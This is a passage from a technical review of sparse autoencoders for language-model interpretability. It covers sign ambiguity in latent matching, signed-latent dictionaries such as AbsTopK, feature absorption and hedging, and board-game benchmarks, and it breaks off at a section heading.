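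This fits the idea of a register, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that each axis might instead represent one abstract property that is hard to name. The two examples from layer 12 could both contrast background information with current events. Either way, a researcher who labelled the latents "casino" and "buyer" after reading one text would be wrong about the next. Nanda solved a similar problem in the Othello model by relabelling its discs "mine" and "yours", but nobody has found such labels for these pairs.

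### A near-perfect match that never fires

Researchers often look for the SAE latent that matches a direction they already know, such as one from a probe. They compute the cosine between this direction and every decoder direction, then pick the latent with the largest value, usually ignoring the sign. Ignoring the sign makes sense when the signs of both directions are arbitrary, but it's a mistake for a non-negative latent, because its encoder responds to only one side of the axis.

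Suppose a feature has direction (1, 0), and an SAE has the two latents below. Each latent's coefficient is the ReLU of the activation's component along that latent's direction. The last column gives the coefficients for the activation (2, 0), in which the feature is present.

| Latent | Direction | Cosine | Cosine without sign | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 0) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.92 |

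Matching latents to the feature by unsigned cosine selects A, which scores as a perfect match even though it points in the opposite direction and never responds to the feature, while signed cosine selects B, which does respond. For example, if the feature is truth, A may well be the falsehood latent.

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) found matches like this in a toy network of the kind that Elhage and colleagues studied. The network had 32 features to store in 8 dimensions, and it kept 22 of them. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on its activations and matched each of the 22 features to a latent by unsigned cosine. Bal presented each feature on its own in 500 inputs and called the match inert if its latent was never active on any of them.

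In one case, features 1 and 8 were almost exactly opposite, with a cosine of −0.9998, and the same latent was the best match for both. Its unsigned cosine with feature 8 was 0.9997, but it was active on every input that contained feature 1 and on none that contained feature 8, so deleting its coefficient had no effect on feature 8.

The same latent could still steer feature 8. Bal gave it a negative coefficient, which the SAE's encoder can never produce, so the decoder added the reverse of the latent's direction. This raised the network's output for feature 8 by 310 times the average change in the other features. In the four other such cases, the ratio was between 143 and 261. A latent can be useless for detecting a feature but very effective for changing it, if the sign is known. Bal's first steering program assumed that every match was positive. When tested on a match with the reverse sign,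 it steered in the wrong direction and the network's final ReLU cut off the result, so the measured effect was exactly zero.

Bal's headline counts need careful interpretation. They compare a good SAE, which keeps only the 4 largest coefficients for each activation, with a poor one that keeps 13. Bal later retrained both with settings that made the results reproducible.

| SAE | Inert, first run | Cosine of at least 0.90, second run | Inert among these, second run |
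|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 of 22 | 22 of 22 | 2 |
| Poor | 17 of 22 | 18 of 22 | 3 |

Only one of the 17 passed the usual standard for a match, a cosine of at least 0.90, and its cosine was 0.92. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents the 17 of 22, or 77 percent, as a share of the features that passed. Bal attributes most of the 17 to competition rather than reversed signs, as other latents had larger coefficients and took all 13 places. The second run better shows how often a close match is inert. All five inert matches in that run had reversed signs, with unsigned cosines between 0.986 and 0.9998. Two of them were in the good SAE, so better training doesn't remove the problem.

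Bal concludes that the SAE learned only one latent for each pair of opposite features. The matching procedure can't establish this, because it keeps only the best match for each feature. If the dictionary also had a latent pointing towards feature 8 with a cosine of 0.999, the procedure would still have chosen the reversed latent, which scored 0.9997. Sign splitting makes such a latent likely. Each feature was present in only 5 percent of inputs, so the middle of the axis was by far the most common value, and the SAE needed some latent or combination of latents to reconstruct feature 8 with positive coefficients. The matches may therefore be inert because the search chose the wrong member of a pair, rather than because the SAE had no latent for the feature.

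It is unclear how common these reversed matches are in language models. Bal tested a published SAE for one layer of GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts such as astronomy and beekeeping. For each concept, Bal wrote eight prompts about it and eight not about it, and took the difference in means as the concept's direction. Even with the matching threshold lowered to a cosine of 0.5, only seven concepts had a match, and one of those matches was inert. The true rate of inert matches could therefore be anywhere from under 1 percent to almost 60 percent, and one case is too few to estimate how often a reversed sign is the cause.

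One latent in this SAE was the closest match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, with a positive cosine for some and a negative one for others. Bal suggests that the dictionary may have too few separate directions for these subjects, but the prompts could also be the cause. When Bal added concepts whose prompts all followed the same template, more of them shared a latent, presumably because the similar wording made their difference-in-means directions similar.

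## Do dictionaries with signed latents put opposites back together?

An SAE needs two latents for one axis because its coefficients can't be negative. Two research groups have removed this restriction, so that one latent could represent "male" with positive coefficients and "female" with negative ones. Many latents in their dictionaries use both signs, but a latent's positive and negative sides seldom have recognisably opposite meanings.

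### Where the restriction comes from

Zhu and colleagues trace the restriction to the penalties behind the usual SAEs. They start from classical sparse coding, where the dictionary *D* and the offset *c* are fixed and the task is to find the coefficients *z* that minimise

½‖h − Dz − c‖² + λR(z)

Here *R* is a penalty on codes that are not sparse. A standard method starts from z = 0 and repeats two steps. The first step moves *z* in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error fastest, which gives u = Dᵀ(h − c) in the first round. The second replaces *u* with the *z* that minimises

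½‖z − u‖² + λR(z)

An SAE's encoder has the same form as one round of this method, with learned weights in place of *D*ᵀ. The penalty determines the activation function:

| Penalty, with no negative coefficients allowed | What happens to each number u | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the coefficients | becomes u − λ, or 0 if that is negative | ReLU |
| Number of non-zero coefficients | stays if it is at least √(2λ), otherwise becomes 0 | JumpReLU |
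| At most *k* non-zero coefficients | stays if it is positive and among the *k* largest, otherwise becomes 0 | TopK |

In the second row, setting λ = 2 gives a threshold of 2. Changing u = 3 to zero adds ½ × 3² = 4.5 to the loss, while keeping it adds 2, so it stays. The same arithmetic would also keep u = −3, but the ban on negative coefficients sets it to zero.

Zhu and colleagues drop the ban from the third row. The new rule, AbsTopK, keeps the *k* numbers that are furthest from zero, whatever their sign. Here are both rules with k = 2:

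| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 3 | −5 | 1 | 0.5 | −2 |
| TopK | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AbsTopK | 3 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

TopK drops the number with the largest absolute value of the five and keeps a small one instead. A TopK dictionary could learn a sixth latent for the direction opposite to latent 2, but AbsTopK doesn't need this extra latent.

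### How well AbsTopK works

Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most sparsity levels. They also compared the three on six benchmark tasks at two layers of each model. AbsTopK scored best in 40 of these 48 comparisons and tied for best in one.

They then used the dictionaries for steering by fixing one latent at a chosen value. The table compares steering with AbsTopK to adding a difference in means. HarmBench measures how safely a model responds to harmful requests, and MMLU measures general knowledge. Higher scores are better on both.

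| Model and layer | HarmBench: unsteered | AbsTopK | Difference in means | MMLU: unsteered | AbsTopK | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 18 | 17.0 | 81.3 | 80.6 | 77.3 | 75.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, 20 | 17.0 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | 19.0 | 70.2 | 70.8 | 52.2 | 51.3 | 51.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16 | 19.0 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 52.2 | 51.0 | 50.8 |

According to the abstract, AbsTopK "matches or even surpasses" the difference in means. "Matches" is fair, since all the gaps are one point or less. The difference in means scores higher on HarmBench in three of the four settings, while AbsTopK is slightly ahead on MMLU in three settings and tied in the fourth. This is a respectable result for a dictionary trained without labels, but the comparison only tests pushing a latent towards one end, so it can't show that the other end has the opposite meaning.

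The evidence that a signed latent can represent opposite meanings is a case study of one latent. Zhu and colleagues show latent 15741 on three pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they use "man" or "woman", such as "In the bustling market, a man stood by the flower stall". Its coefficient is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in all three pairs, which a non-negative latent couldn't do. The case study doesn't show what else the latent responds to or how common such latents are.

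A later test gave less favourable results. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) used the same procedure to train TopK and AbsTopK dictionaries on synthetic data and on real data from Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2. The synthetic data came from 4,096 random directions with coefficients of both signs. The researchers trained each dictionary several times from different random starting points and measured how similar the directions were between runs, on a scale where 1 means identical.

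| Data | Error, TopK | Error, AbsTopK | Similarity between runs, TopK | Similarity between runs, AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.447 | 0.318 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.166 | 0.177 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| DINOv2 | 0.217 | 0.235 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

AbsTopK was far better on synthetic data built from signed variables, but it reconstructed real activations slightly worse than TopK. Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain why their results disagree with those of Zhu and colleagues. Alternatively, real activations may contain fewer evenly balanced signed variables than the synthetic data, which would reduce AbsTopK's advantage.

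Results also differed on a benchmark task that starts with a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, which therefore confuses profession with gender. Researchers set the gender latents to zero and measure how much of the confusion disappears. AbsTopK beat TopK in all eight of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons on this task, but Nelson and colleagues found a score of 0.330 for AbsTopK and 0.381 for TopK. They note that the task may favour TopK, because zero in a TopK dictionary means that a concept is absent. In a signed latent for male and female, zero is the midpoint between them.

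Signed latents also bring back the sign ambiguity, so Nelson and colleagues count two dictionaries as the same even if they differ in the signs of some latents. "Man" could be positive in one training run and negative in the next. A monitor built on such a latent needs a few labelled examples after every retraining to determine which sign means "man".

### One latent with two thresholds

AbsTopK keeps a fixed number of coefficients for every token. Wieciech and colleagues instead let the number vary, by giving each latent a dead zone around zero. In its simplest form, their sign-aware gated SAE measures how far an activation extends along a latent's direction *d*,

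t = d·(h − c)

and sets the coefficient to *t* if *t* is above a threshold θ or below −θ, and to zero otherwise. With θ = 2, the values 5, 1 and −4 become 5, 0 and −4. Soft thresholding would give 3, 0 and −2, which understates the two values it keeps.

Recall that H(1 − p/2) signed latents can replace H non-negative ones if a fraction *p* of the features come in exactly opposite pairs. The signed design stores up to three extra numbers per latent, for its thresholds and scales. For activations of 2,048 numbers, it saves space overall if

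(1 − p/2)(2048 + 3) < 2048

which holds when *p* is above 6/2051, or about 0.29 percent. That is a low bar, but the calculation assumes that training finds the pairs.

Signed latents put opposites back together in a simple synthetic test. Wieciech and colleagues generated activations from 128 signed axes. A non-negative gated SAE with 128 latents recovered part of the positive side of the axes and almost nothing of the negative side. With 256 latents it recovered both sides, and the signed version did equally well with 128. A harder toy test placed 16 pairs of opposite features in a plane. When two or more pairs were active at once, fewer than 5 percent of the pairs ended up in a single latent. The researchers therefore limit their claim of one latent per pair to cases where only one pair is active at a time, which is not the situation in a language model.

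They then trained dictionaries on Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B at three sites in a middle layer: the output of its attention heads, the output of its MLP (the part that processes each token separately), and the activation the layer passes on. The table compares a signed dictionary of 16,384 latents with non-negative gated ones, with about 64 latents active per token. R² is the share of the variation in the activations that a dictionary reconstructs, and a dead latent is one that is never active.

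| Model and site | R², against 32,768 latents | Dead latents, against 32,768 | R², against 16,384 latents | Dead latents, against 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, MLP | +0.016 | −74 points | +0.017 | −48 points |
| Pythia, attention | −0.008 | −35 points | −0.008 | −26 points |
| Pythia, whole activation | +0.0005 | −54 points | +0.0001 | −2 points |
| SmolLM3, MLP | +0.022 | −82 points | +0.013 | −52 points |
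| SmolLM3, attention | −0.007 | −62 points | −0.006 | −57 points |
| SmolLM3, whole activation | −0.001 | −41 points | −0.002 | +10 points |

The signed dictionary reconstructs the MLP outputs clearly better and Pythia's whole activation equally well, but it does slightly worse at the other three sites. On SmolLM3's whole activation, it also has more dead latents than a non-negative dictionary of the same size. With more latents active, the larger non-negative dictionary's advantage on SmolLM3's attention output grows to 0.025.

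The signed dictionary may match one twice its size because it keeps more latents in use, rather than because it stores opposites together, which is the saving the formula predicts. On Pythia's MLP output, 74 percent of the larger dictionary's 32,768 latents are dead, meaning that they do nothing. That leaves about 8,600 working latents, while nearly all of the signed dictionary's 16,384 are alive, perhaps because a latent that can respond on either side is less likely to die. Wieciech and colleagues attribute the advantage to storing opposites together, and point out that the signed dictionary does best where many of its latents use both signs. At the sites where it wins or ties, 28 to 77 percent of its latents do so, compared with 8 to 32 percent at the others.

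Training can also fail badly. With 32,768 latents on SmolLM3's whole activation, the signed dictionary's R² averaged −0.006 at the same sparsity and fell as low as −4.3 at others. (A negative R² is worse than always guessing the average activation.) The smaller signed dictionary stayed above 0.98, but its training reset the thresholds of dead latents and the larger one's did not, so comparing the two gives little evidence about whether width caused the failure. Wieciech and colleagues found in their training records that failures typically began within a few steps of when the thresholds were allowed to change. Smaller dictionaries also failed when trained without resets, and no run with resets collapsed.

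### What the two sides mean

One of the first examples that Wieciech and colleagues picked out is a latent in Pythia-1B that is positive on sentences about education-reform groups such as "Parent Revolution" and negative on text about media companies owned by Rupert Murdoch. The latent looks meaningful at a glance because both subjects are recognisable, but they are hardly opposites. The examples were also selected, and anyone who looks through enough latents will find some pair that seems to fit together.

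To avoid this, they ran a blinded audit. They sampled 150 latents that used both signs, 25 from each of the six combinations of model and site. For each side of a latent, they collected 12 passages, eight with the strongest responses and four chosen at random from those where that side was active. Two language models judged the passages independently, with no information about which latent or method they came from. Each judge first described the two sides and then decided whether they were opposites, belonged to the same subject without being opposites, were unrelated, or were too unclear to classify.

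The judges agreed on a verdict of opposition for only 2 of 135 signed latents, or 1.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 4.7 percent. Random pairings of sides from different latents gave 0 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. The share of unrelated pairs was also about the same everywhere:

| What the judges compared | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|
| Two sides of a sign-aware latent | 64% |
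| Two sides of an AbsTopK latent | 59% |
| Two non-negative latents in nearly opposite directions | 63% |
| Sides of two different latents, paired at random | 65% |

In the third row, nearly opposite latents look no more related than random pairs, but they should look more related if non-negative dictionaries regularly cut meaningful axes in half. One of the rare exceptions was a latent in Pythia-1B that separated concrete, countable nouns from abstract plural ones, a contrast that both judges described independently.

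The judges agreed only moderately, halfway between chance and perfect agreement on the usual scale. When both sets of passages came from the same side of one latent, they recognised a relation in 75 percent of cases. But they identified all four of the clear opposites that the researchers had planted, so they could recognise opposition when it was plain. A bigger limitation is that only 36 percent of the signed latents had two sides that both judges could interpret even partly. The audit shows that judges can seldom name an opposition from a dozen passages, but it can't rule out axes that are real but hard to put into words.

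Wieciech and colleagues say in hindsight that the training objective predicts this result. Nothing in it rewards opposite meanings. It rewards pairing features that seldom occur together and whose directions are already nearly opposite. Suppose two features are equally strong, never occur together, and have directions with a cosine of *c*, which is zero or negative. If one latent has to serve both, the best direction for it loses a share

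(1 + c)/2

of their squared length. An exactly opposite pair loses nothing, a pair with a cosine of −0.8 loses 10 percent, and a pair at right angles loses half. When a dictionary is short of entries, accepting a moderate loss may be better than leaving a feature out.

### One latent as a two-way control

The same researchers also tested how changing a latent's coefficient affects the model's predictions. To move a coefficient from its current value *a* to *a*′, they added (a′ − a)d to the activation. They compared a strongly positive setting with a strongly negative one by measuring how each changed the log-probability of every possible next token. Their score is 1 if the two settings have exactly opposite effects across the vocabulary, 0 if the effects are unrelated, and −1 if they are the same.

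| What the researchers moved | Score |
|---|---|
| Sign-aware latents, Pythia-1B | 0.92 to 0.97 |
| Sign-aware latents, SmolLM3-3B | 0.52 to 0.80 |
| AbsTopK latents | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Random directions, by the same distance | −0.49 to −0.35 |
| Pairs of nearly opposite non-negative latents | −0.71 to −0.38 |

Pushing a single signed latent in opposite directions has opposite effects, and intermediate settings mostly have intermediate effects. Pushing either way along a random direction degrades the predictions similarly. The pairs of non-negative latents behaved like the random directions, so Wieciech and colleagues conclude that such a pair does not implement a single axis.

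This result does not conflict with the audit, because opposite effects don't require opposite meanings. In a model's last step, subtracting a vector exactly reverses the effect of adding it, so any direction would score 1 there, even if its two ends represented unrelated things such as apostrophes and volcanoes. This isn't guaranteed in the middle layers, as the random directions show. A high score there suggests that the later layers respond to the latent's direction in an orderly way, but it doesn't show that the two ends belong to one concept.

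The failure of the non-negative pairs is harder to interpret. If two latents pointed in exactly opposite directions, raising one while lowering the other would move the activation along a single line, just as changing a signed latent does, so using two latents instead of one can't by itself explain the difference. More likely, the matched pairs were only roughly opposite, or the settings moved the activations by different amounts. Sun and colleagues' steering experiments suggest that some closely matched pairs do work in both directions.

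### Real axes or packed features?

Signed latents may recover axes that non-negative dictionaries had split in two, or they may pack two unrelated features into one entry to save space. The latent for "man" and "woman" supports the first reading, but the audit supports the second for most latents.

The share of latents that use both signs also favours packing. On Pythia's MLP output, 28 percent of latents in the smaller sign-aware dictionary had enough activity on both sides to measure, compared with every latent in the AbsTopK dictionary. Both dictionaries reconstructed the same activations, so the share seems to depend heavily on the rule that selects the coefficients. If two-sided latents simply reflected the model's axes, the two shares should be much closer.

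The similarity between runs, however, suggests that AbsTopK does not pair features arbitrarily. Arbitrary pairing would probably make its directions vary more from run to run than TopK's, but they varied less. This could also happen if the model itself represents two unrelated features as opposite directions on one line, as Elhage and colleagues' toy networks did. A signed latent would then recover that line on every run, even though its two ends were unrelated.

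Telling these cases apart takes two tests. The first checks whether a latent's positive and negative sides lie on the same line. Researchers could retrain the decoder with separate directions for each latent's positive and negative coefficients. If the two directions remain opposite and the reconstruction doesn't improve, the line is present in the activations. If the directions stop being opposite and the reconstruction error falls, the original dictionary had forced two features onto one line.

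The second test checks whether the two sides of a latent have opposite meanings. Someone who has seen only the positive side describes it and writes texts with the opposite property, and the researchers check whether those texts make the coefficient negative. The writer must not see the negative side, because they could then flip the sign even if the two sides were unrelated. For example, if a latent were positive for apostrophes and negative for volcanoes, they could replace an apostrophe with the word "volcano". No one who had seen only the apostrophes would guess volcanoes, whereas someone who knew only that a latent responds to "man" would probably guess "woman".

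| Case | Two separate decoder directions | Texts written as opposites |
|---|---|---|
| One signed variable | stay opposite | flip the sign |
| Unrelated features that the model keeps on one line | stay opposite | don't flip the sign |
| Unrelated features that the dictionary forces together | move apart | don't flip the sign |

The second test works only for latents with a side that someone can describe, which excludes many of the latents in the audit. Until such results exist, it is safer to treat the two sides of a signed latent as separate features and label each from its own examples.

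### Latents that multiply

Bilinear autoencoders allow negative values in a different way. In Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, each latent multiplies two linear readings of the activation:

z = (l·h)(r·h)

Replacing *h* with −*h* flips the sign of both readings and leaves their product unchanged. If *l* and *r* both equal the direction of a signed variable, the values 5 and −5 both give 25, so the latent shows how far the activation is from zero along that direction but not on which side. The training target is also the same for *h* and −*h*, because the autoencoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of numbers in the activation.

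A bilinear latent is still negative when its two readings have opposite signs. If *l* reads the first coordinate and *r* the second, (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both give 6, while (2, −3) gives −6. The sign shows whether the two variables have the same sign, which is the exclusive-or that a linear probe can't compute. In the Othello model, such a latent could in principle compute a disc's colour by multiplying "mine or yours" by whose turn it is, if both variables are centred on zero.

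Dooms and Gauderis designed the method to find curved arrangements. In Qwen3-0.6B, they found an off-centre circle for the first digits of a year. About half of the roughly 50 groups of latents they inspected had some nonlinear structure. They left steering and other causal tests to future work. To determine the sign of a single signed variable, a bilinear latent must be combined with an ordinary linear reading.

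## What do sparse dictionaries do with categories of many members?

An SAE needs at most two latents for a signed variable. A category such as "dog" is harder, because it has many members and every labrador is also a dog. Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary can't contain one latent for dogs and another for labradors that are both active on the word "labrador".

### Which latents can coexist

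Dorrell's condition concerns the tokens on which a latent is off. Take two latents, A and B, that are sometimes both off. Among the tokens on which A is off, B's coefficient must somewhere reach at least

(1 − cosine of their directions) × (B's average coefficient over all tokens)

Suppose a "labrador" latent is active on 2 percent of tokens, always with a coefficient of 1, and its direction is at right angles to that of a "dog" latent. Its average coefficient is 0.02, so to pass, it must reach 0.02 on some token where "dog" is off. It never does, because "dog" is on for every labrador. The pair also fails at any other angle, unless the two directions are identical. "Labrador" and "poodle" pass because "labrador" reaches 1 when "poodle" is off, and the threshold is at most 0.04 even if their directions are opposite.

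If a pair fails, some small change to the code would lower the loss, so training should move away from that code. Feature splitting and feature absorption both avoid the failure by turning a hierarchy into a set of mutually exclusive categories. In splitting, the dictionary has a latent for each breed and none for dogs in general. In absorption, the dictionary keeps a general "dog" latent, but it is inactive on labradors, and the "labrador" latent adds the "dog" direction instead. Dorrell treats absorption as a kind of splitting with one extra category, for dogs of no listed breed.

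Exclusive categories are usually stable. Suppose a variable has K values, with one latent for each, and doesn't apply to some tokens. If *q*ⱼ is the share of tokens with value *j*, the condition for latent *k* is that the sum of

qⱼ(1 − cosine between latents j and k)

over all the other values is at most 1. Directions at right angles always pass, since the shares of the other values add up to less than 1. If the variable doesn't apply to at least half of all tokens, every arrangement of directions passes.

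However, using one latent per role, all at right angles, fails for the text of a chat, because every token has a role. Dorrell's rule for the offset suggests that if each role's activations sit at a single point and more than half of all tokens are the assistant's, the best offset is the assistant's point. The dictionary would then need latents for the system, the user and tools, but none for the assistant. A researcher who searched it for an assistant latent would not find one, although the model represents all four roles.

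Dorrell tested the condition on a published SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using about 65,000 tokens of web text similar to the text it was trained on. Roughly 3,700 latents were active often enough to test, and none of their 14 million ordered pairs failed. However, a single token with the specific latent on and the general one off can be enough for a pair to pass, so the result rules out only strict hierarchies, not loose ones.

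Failures appeared when Dorrell applied the same SAE to activations from other layers:

| Layer of the activations | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that fail | 146 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Unfamiliar text had a similar effect. Failures occurred on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, but not on English Wikipedia. For example, one latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". It is active so widely on French text that some grammar latents fire only when it does, but on English text they almost always fire without it. So a hierarchy between two latents on new text may reflect the change of text rather than anything in the model.

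### A latent that skips "short"

Absorption is the more troublesome outcome, because the general latent looks right on most examples. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named it and explained it with the word "short". Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are features at right angles, each with strength 1. Two latents, one for each feature, reconstruct the word with coefficients that total 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs it equally well with a coefficient of √2, or about 1.41. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower with the single latent, provided the "starts with S" latent stays off. The encoder can keep it off by subtracting the "short" direction from that latent's encoder weights.

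The exclusion can be partial. In one toy experiment, the general feature was absent in 5 percent of the specific feature's appearances. When both were present, the general latent's coefficient fell to 0.67 instead of zero.

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of single words. They trained a linear probe for each letter and compared its F1 score with that of the closest latent in published SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. F1 combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases detected), and a perfect detector scores 1. No SAE scored as high as the probes.

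In one layer 3 SAE, the best latent for "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". A second latent, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead. Its cosine with the S probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly as the main latent usually does, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

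Chanin and colleagues then set latents to zero one at a time. Zeroing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than zeroing any other. After they removed the S direction from the latent, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the latent carries first-letter information and that the model uses that information.

Ordinary splitting was less harmful than absorption. Another SAE had one latent for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". A researcher can recognise both latents and combine them. Absorption leaves gaps that are hard to predict, and a latent's strongest examples won't reveal them because they show only where it fires. If a general "user text" latent had such a gap for questions about tax, a monitor that relied on it would miss all of those questions.

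Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts absorption because it requires the main latents to be completely inactive and a single other latent to have a dominant effect. It therefore misses partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents.

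### When the dictionary is too narrow

A narrower dictionary may absorb less, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that a dictionary with too few latents mixes features together. They trained an SAE with a single latent on two features at right angles. The first feature was present 25 percent of the time, and they varied how the second depended on it.

| Second feature when the first is present | When the first is absent | What the latent adds to the first feature |
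|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | nothing |
| 20% | 0% | some of the second feature |
| 20% | 10% | some of the second feature, unless the sparsity penalty is high |
| 10% | 20% | a negative amount of the second feature |

This mixing is called feature hedging. It happens because reconstructing two features imperfectly can leave a smaller error than reconstructing one perfectly and ignoring the other. In the second and fourth rows, raising the sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the mixing doesn't make the latent fire more often.

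The features in the last row are only less likely to occur together, but a short calculation gives the sign for strictly exclusive ones. Suppose 25 percent of tokens are a user's and 20 percent are a tool's, and the only latent tracks the user. When it is off, the token is a tool's 20/75, or 27 percent, of the time. The offset that best fits those tokens therefore contains 0.27 of the tool direction. User tokens contain none of it, so the latent has to cancel that part of the offset. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, its direction is

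user − 0.27 × tool

The cosine between this latent and the tool direction is −0.26, although the model represents the two roles at right angles. A researcher who read the latent's direction as the model's own would conclude that users and tools are partial opposites. Exclusive features thus merge with opposite signs, while a general feature and its members merge with the same sign. (Dorrell derives the second case as well. An optimal dictionary with a "dog" latent and no "labrador" latent has to mix some "labrador" into "dog".)

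To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs of 128 to 65,536 latents, mainly on Gemma 2 2B. They then added 64 latents to each SAE and continued training it, alongside a copy without the additions. Old latents that contained parts of the features tracked by the new ones should lose those parts. At every width, the old latents changed more along the new latents' directions than along random ones, and the effect was much larger at 4,096 latents and below. In one SAE, the old latent that lost the most to a new latent for web page style sheets was one for "rel", an attribute used to link them. The measure ignores signs, so it doesn't show how much of the mixing comes from exclusive features.

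Absorption grows with width and hedging shrinks with it, so no single width avoids both. A Matryoshka SAE combines several widths. For example, its first 128 latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must its first 512, and so on. If a general latent among the first 128 fails to fire where it should, later latents can't compensate in the 128-latent reconstruction, which reduces absorption. But those 128 latents form a very narrow dictionary, so hedging increases among them.

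In the encoder, hedging adds some "labrador" to the "dog" latent's reading, while absorption subtracts it. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance these errors by adjusting how much the inner levels count in the loss. In a toy hierarchy with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 for the inner level made the errors nearly cancel. On Gemma, giving each level about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one outperformed both the ordinary and the standard Matryoshka designs on several benchmarks. Higher weights did better on one benchmark, a result the researchers could not fully explain. They also show that a single weight can't always balance every feature.

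### Boards whose true state is known

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so it is hard to say what share of them an SAE recovers. Board games allow a better test. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs each on a chess model and on the Othello model whose board researchers had already decoded with linear probes. They used activations from just before white's move, so "mine" always meant white.

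They scored each SAE on coverage and board reconstruction. For coverage, they took each fact about the board, such as "there is a white disc on D1", found the single latent that detected it best, and averaged the F1 scores. For board reconstruction, they first found every latent that was at least 95 percent precise for some fact. They then predicted that a fact was true whenever any of its latents was active, and scored the resulting board. Empty squares didn't count. The table shows the best scores.

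| Game and score | SAE on a model with random weights | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The Othello SAEs recovered nearly the whole board, yet the best single latent for a typical fact was mediocre. Splitting each fact across several latents would produce this pattern. Suppose three latents each detect a white disc on D1 in a different third of the positions that have one, with no false positives. Each latent has an F1 of only 0.5, but together they detect every case. There are other possible explanations, such as the best coverage and the best reconstruction coming from different SAEs.

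The design of the SAE also matters. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) compared eight designs on the Othello model, each with 8,192 latents and a similar number active at a time (about 184 to 260). Their reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. The lack of a latent for some fact in one of these dictionaries is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent that fact.

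### Putting the pieces back together

If a dictionary has split a categorical variable, a researcher can look for latents with similar directions, latents that never fire together, and groups of latents whose directions fit into a small subspace. *Feature Hedging* cites Engels and colleagues for the point that a single direction can't express some features. The days of the week are a clear example, because some language models arrange them in a circle.

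Suppose each weekday's activation is the dictionary's offset, plus a shared "weekday" component of length 2, plus a point on a circle of radius 1. Since most text doesn't mention weekdays, the offset lies far from all seven. The days lie in seven different directions from it, so a sufficiently wide dictionary should give each day its own latent. By Dorrell's condition, there should be no separate "weekday" latent that is active on all of them. The directions of the seven latents have these cosines:

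| Days apart | Cosine | Cosine after subtracting the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.76 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 |

A search for similar directions would easily find the days of the week, because splitting has put their shared component into each day's direction. It would miss a variable whose values share no component, such as roles whose directions are at right angles. The days' circular arrangement appears only after subtracting their average. Monday then looks nearly opposite to Thursday and Friday because seven points are spaced evenly around a circle, not because those days have opposite meanings.

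High similarity can also mean that several latents represent the same information. *Tree SAE* (2026), which learns a hierarchy of latents, uses the first-letter task to test for absorption and splitting. It also averages each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other latent, and treats a high average as a sign of redundancy. The weekday latents would score 0.92 on this measure, although each represents a different day.

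The dimension of the subspace gives stronger evidence. One can rebuild the activations from the group's latents alone, subtract their average and count the dimensions that remain. Seven unrelated directions would leave six dimensions, as would a simplex with seven corners, but the seven days of the week leave only two. Twelve months on a circle would also leave two instead of eleven. A group that spans so few dimensions is unlikely to be an accident. But this test can't confirm an ordinary category whose values form a simplex, because the same number of unrelated latents would leave just as many dimensions.

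Dooms and Gauderis instead find groups using only the weights of their bilinear autoencoders, so they don't need a sample of text in which every value appears. Besides their circle for the digits of a year, they found a triangle for shades of meaning of the word "new", though a triangle is weaker evidence of structure than a circle.

### Latents that never fire together

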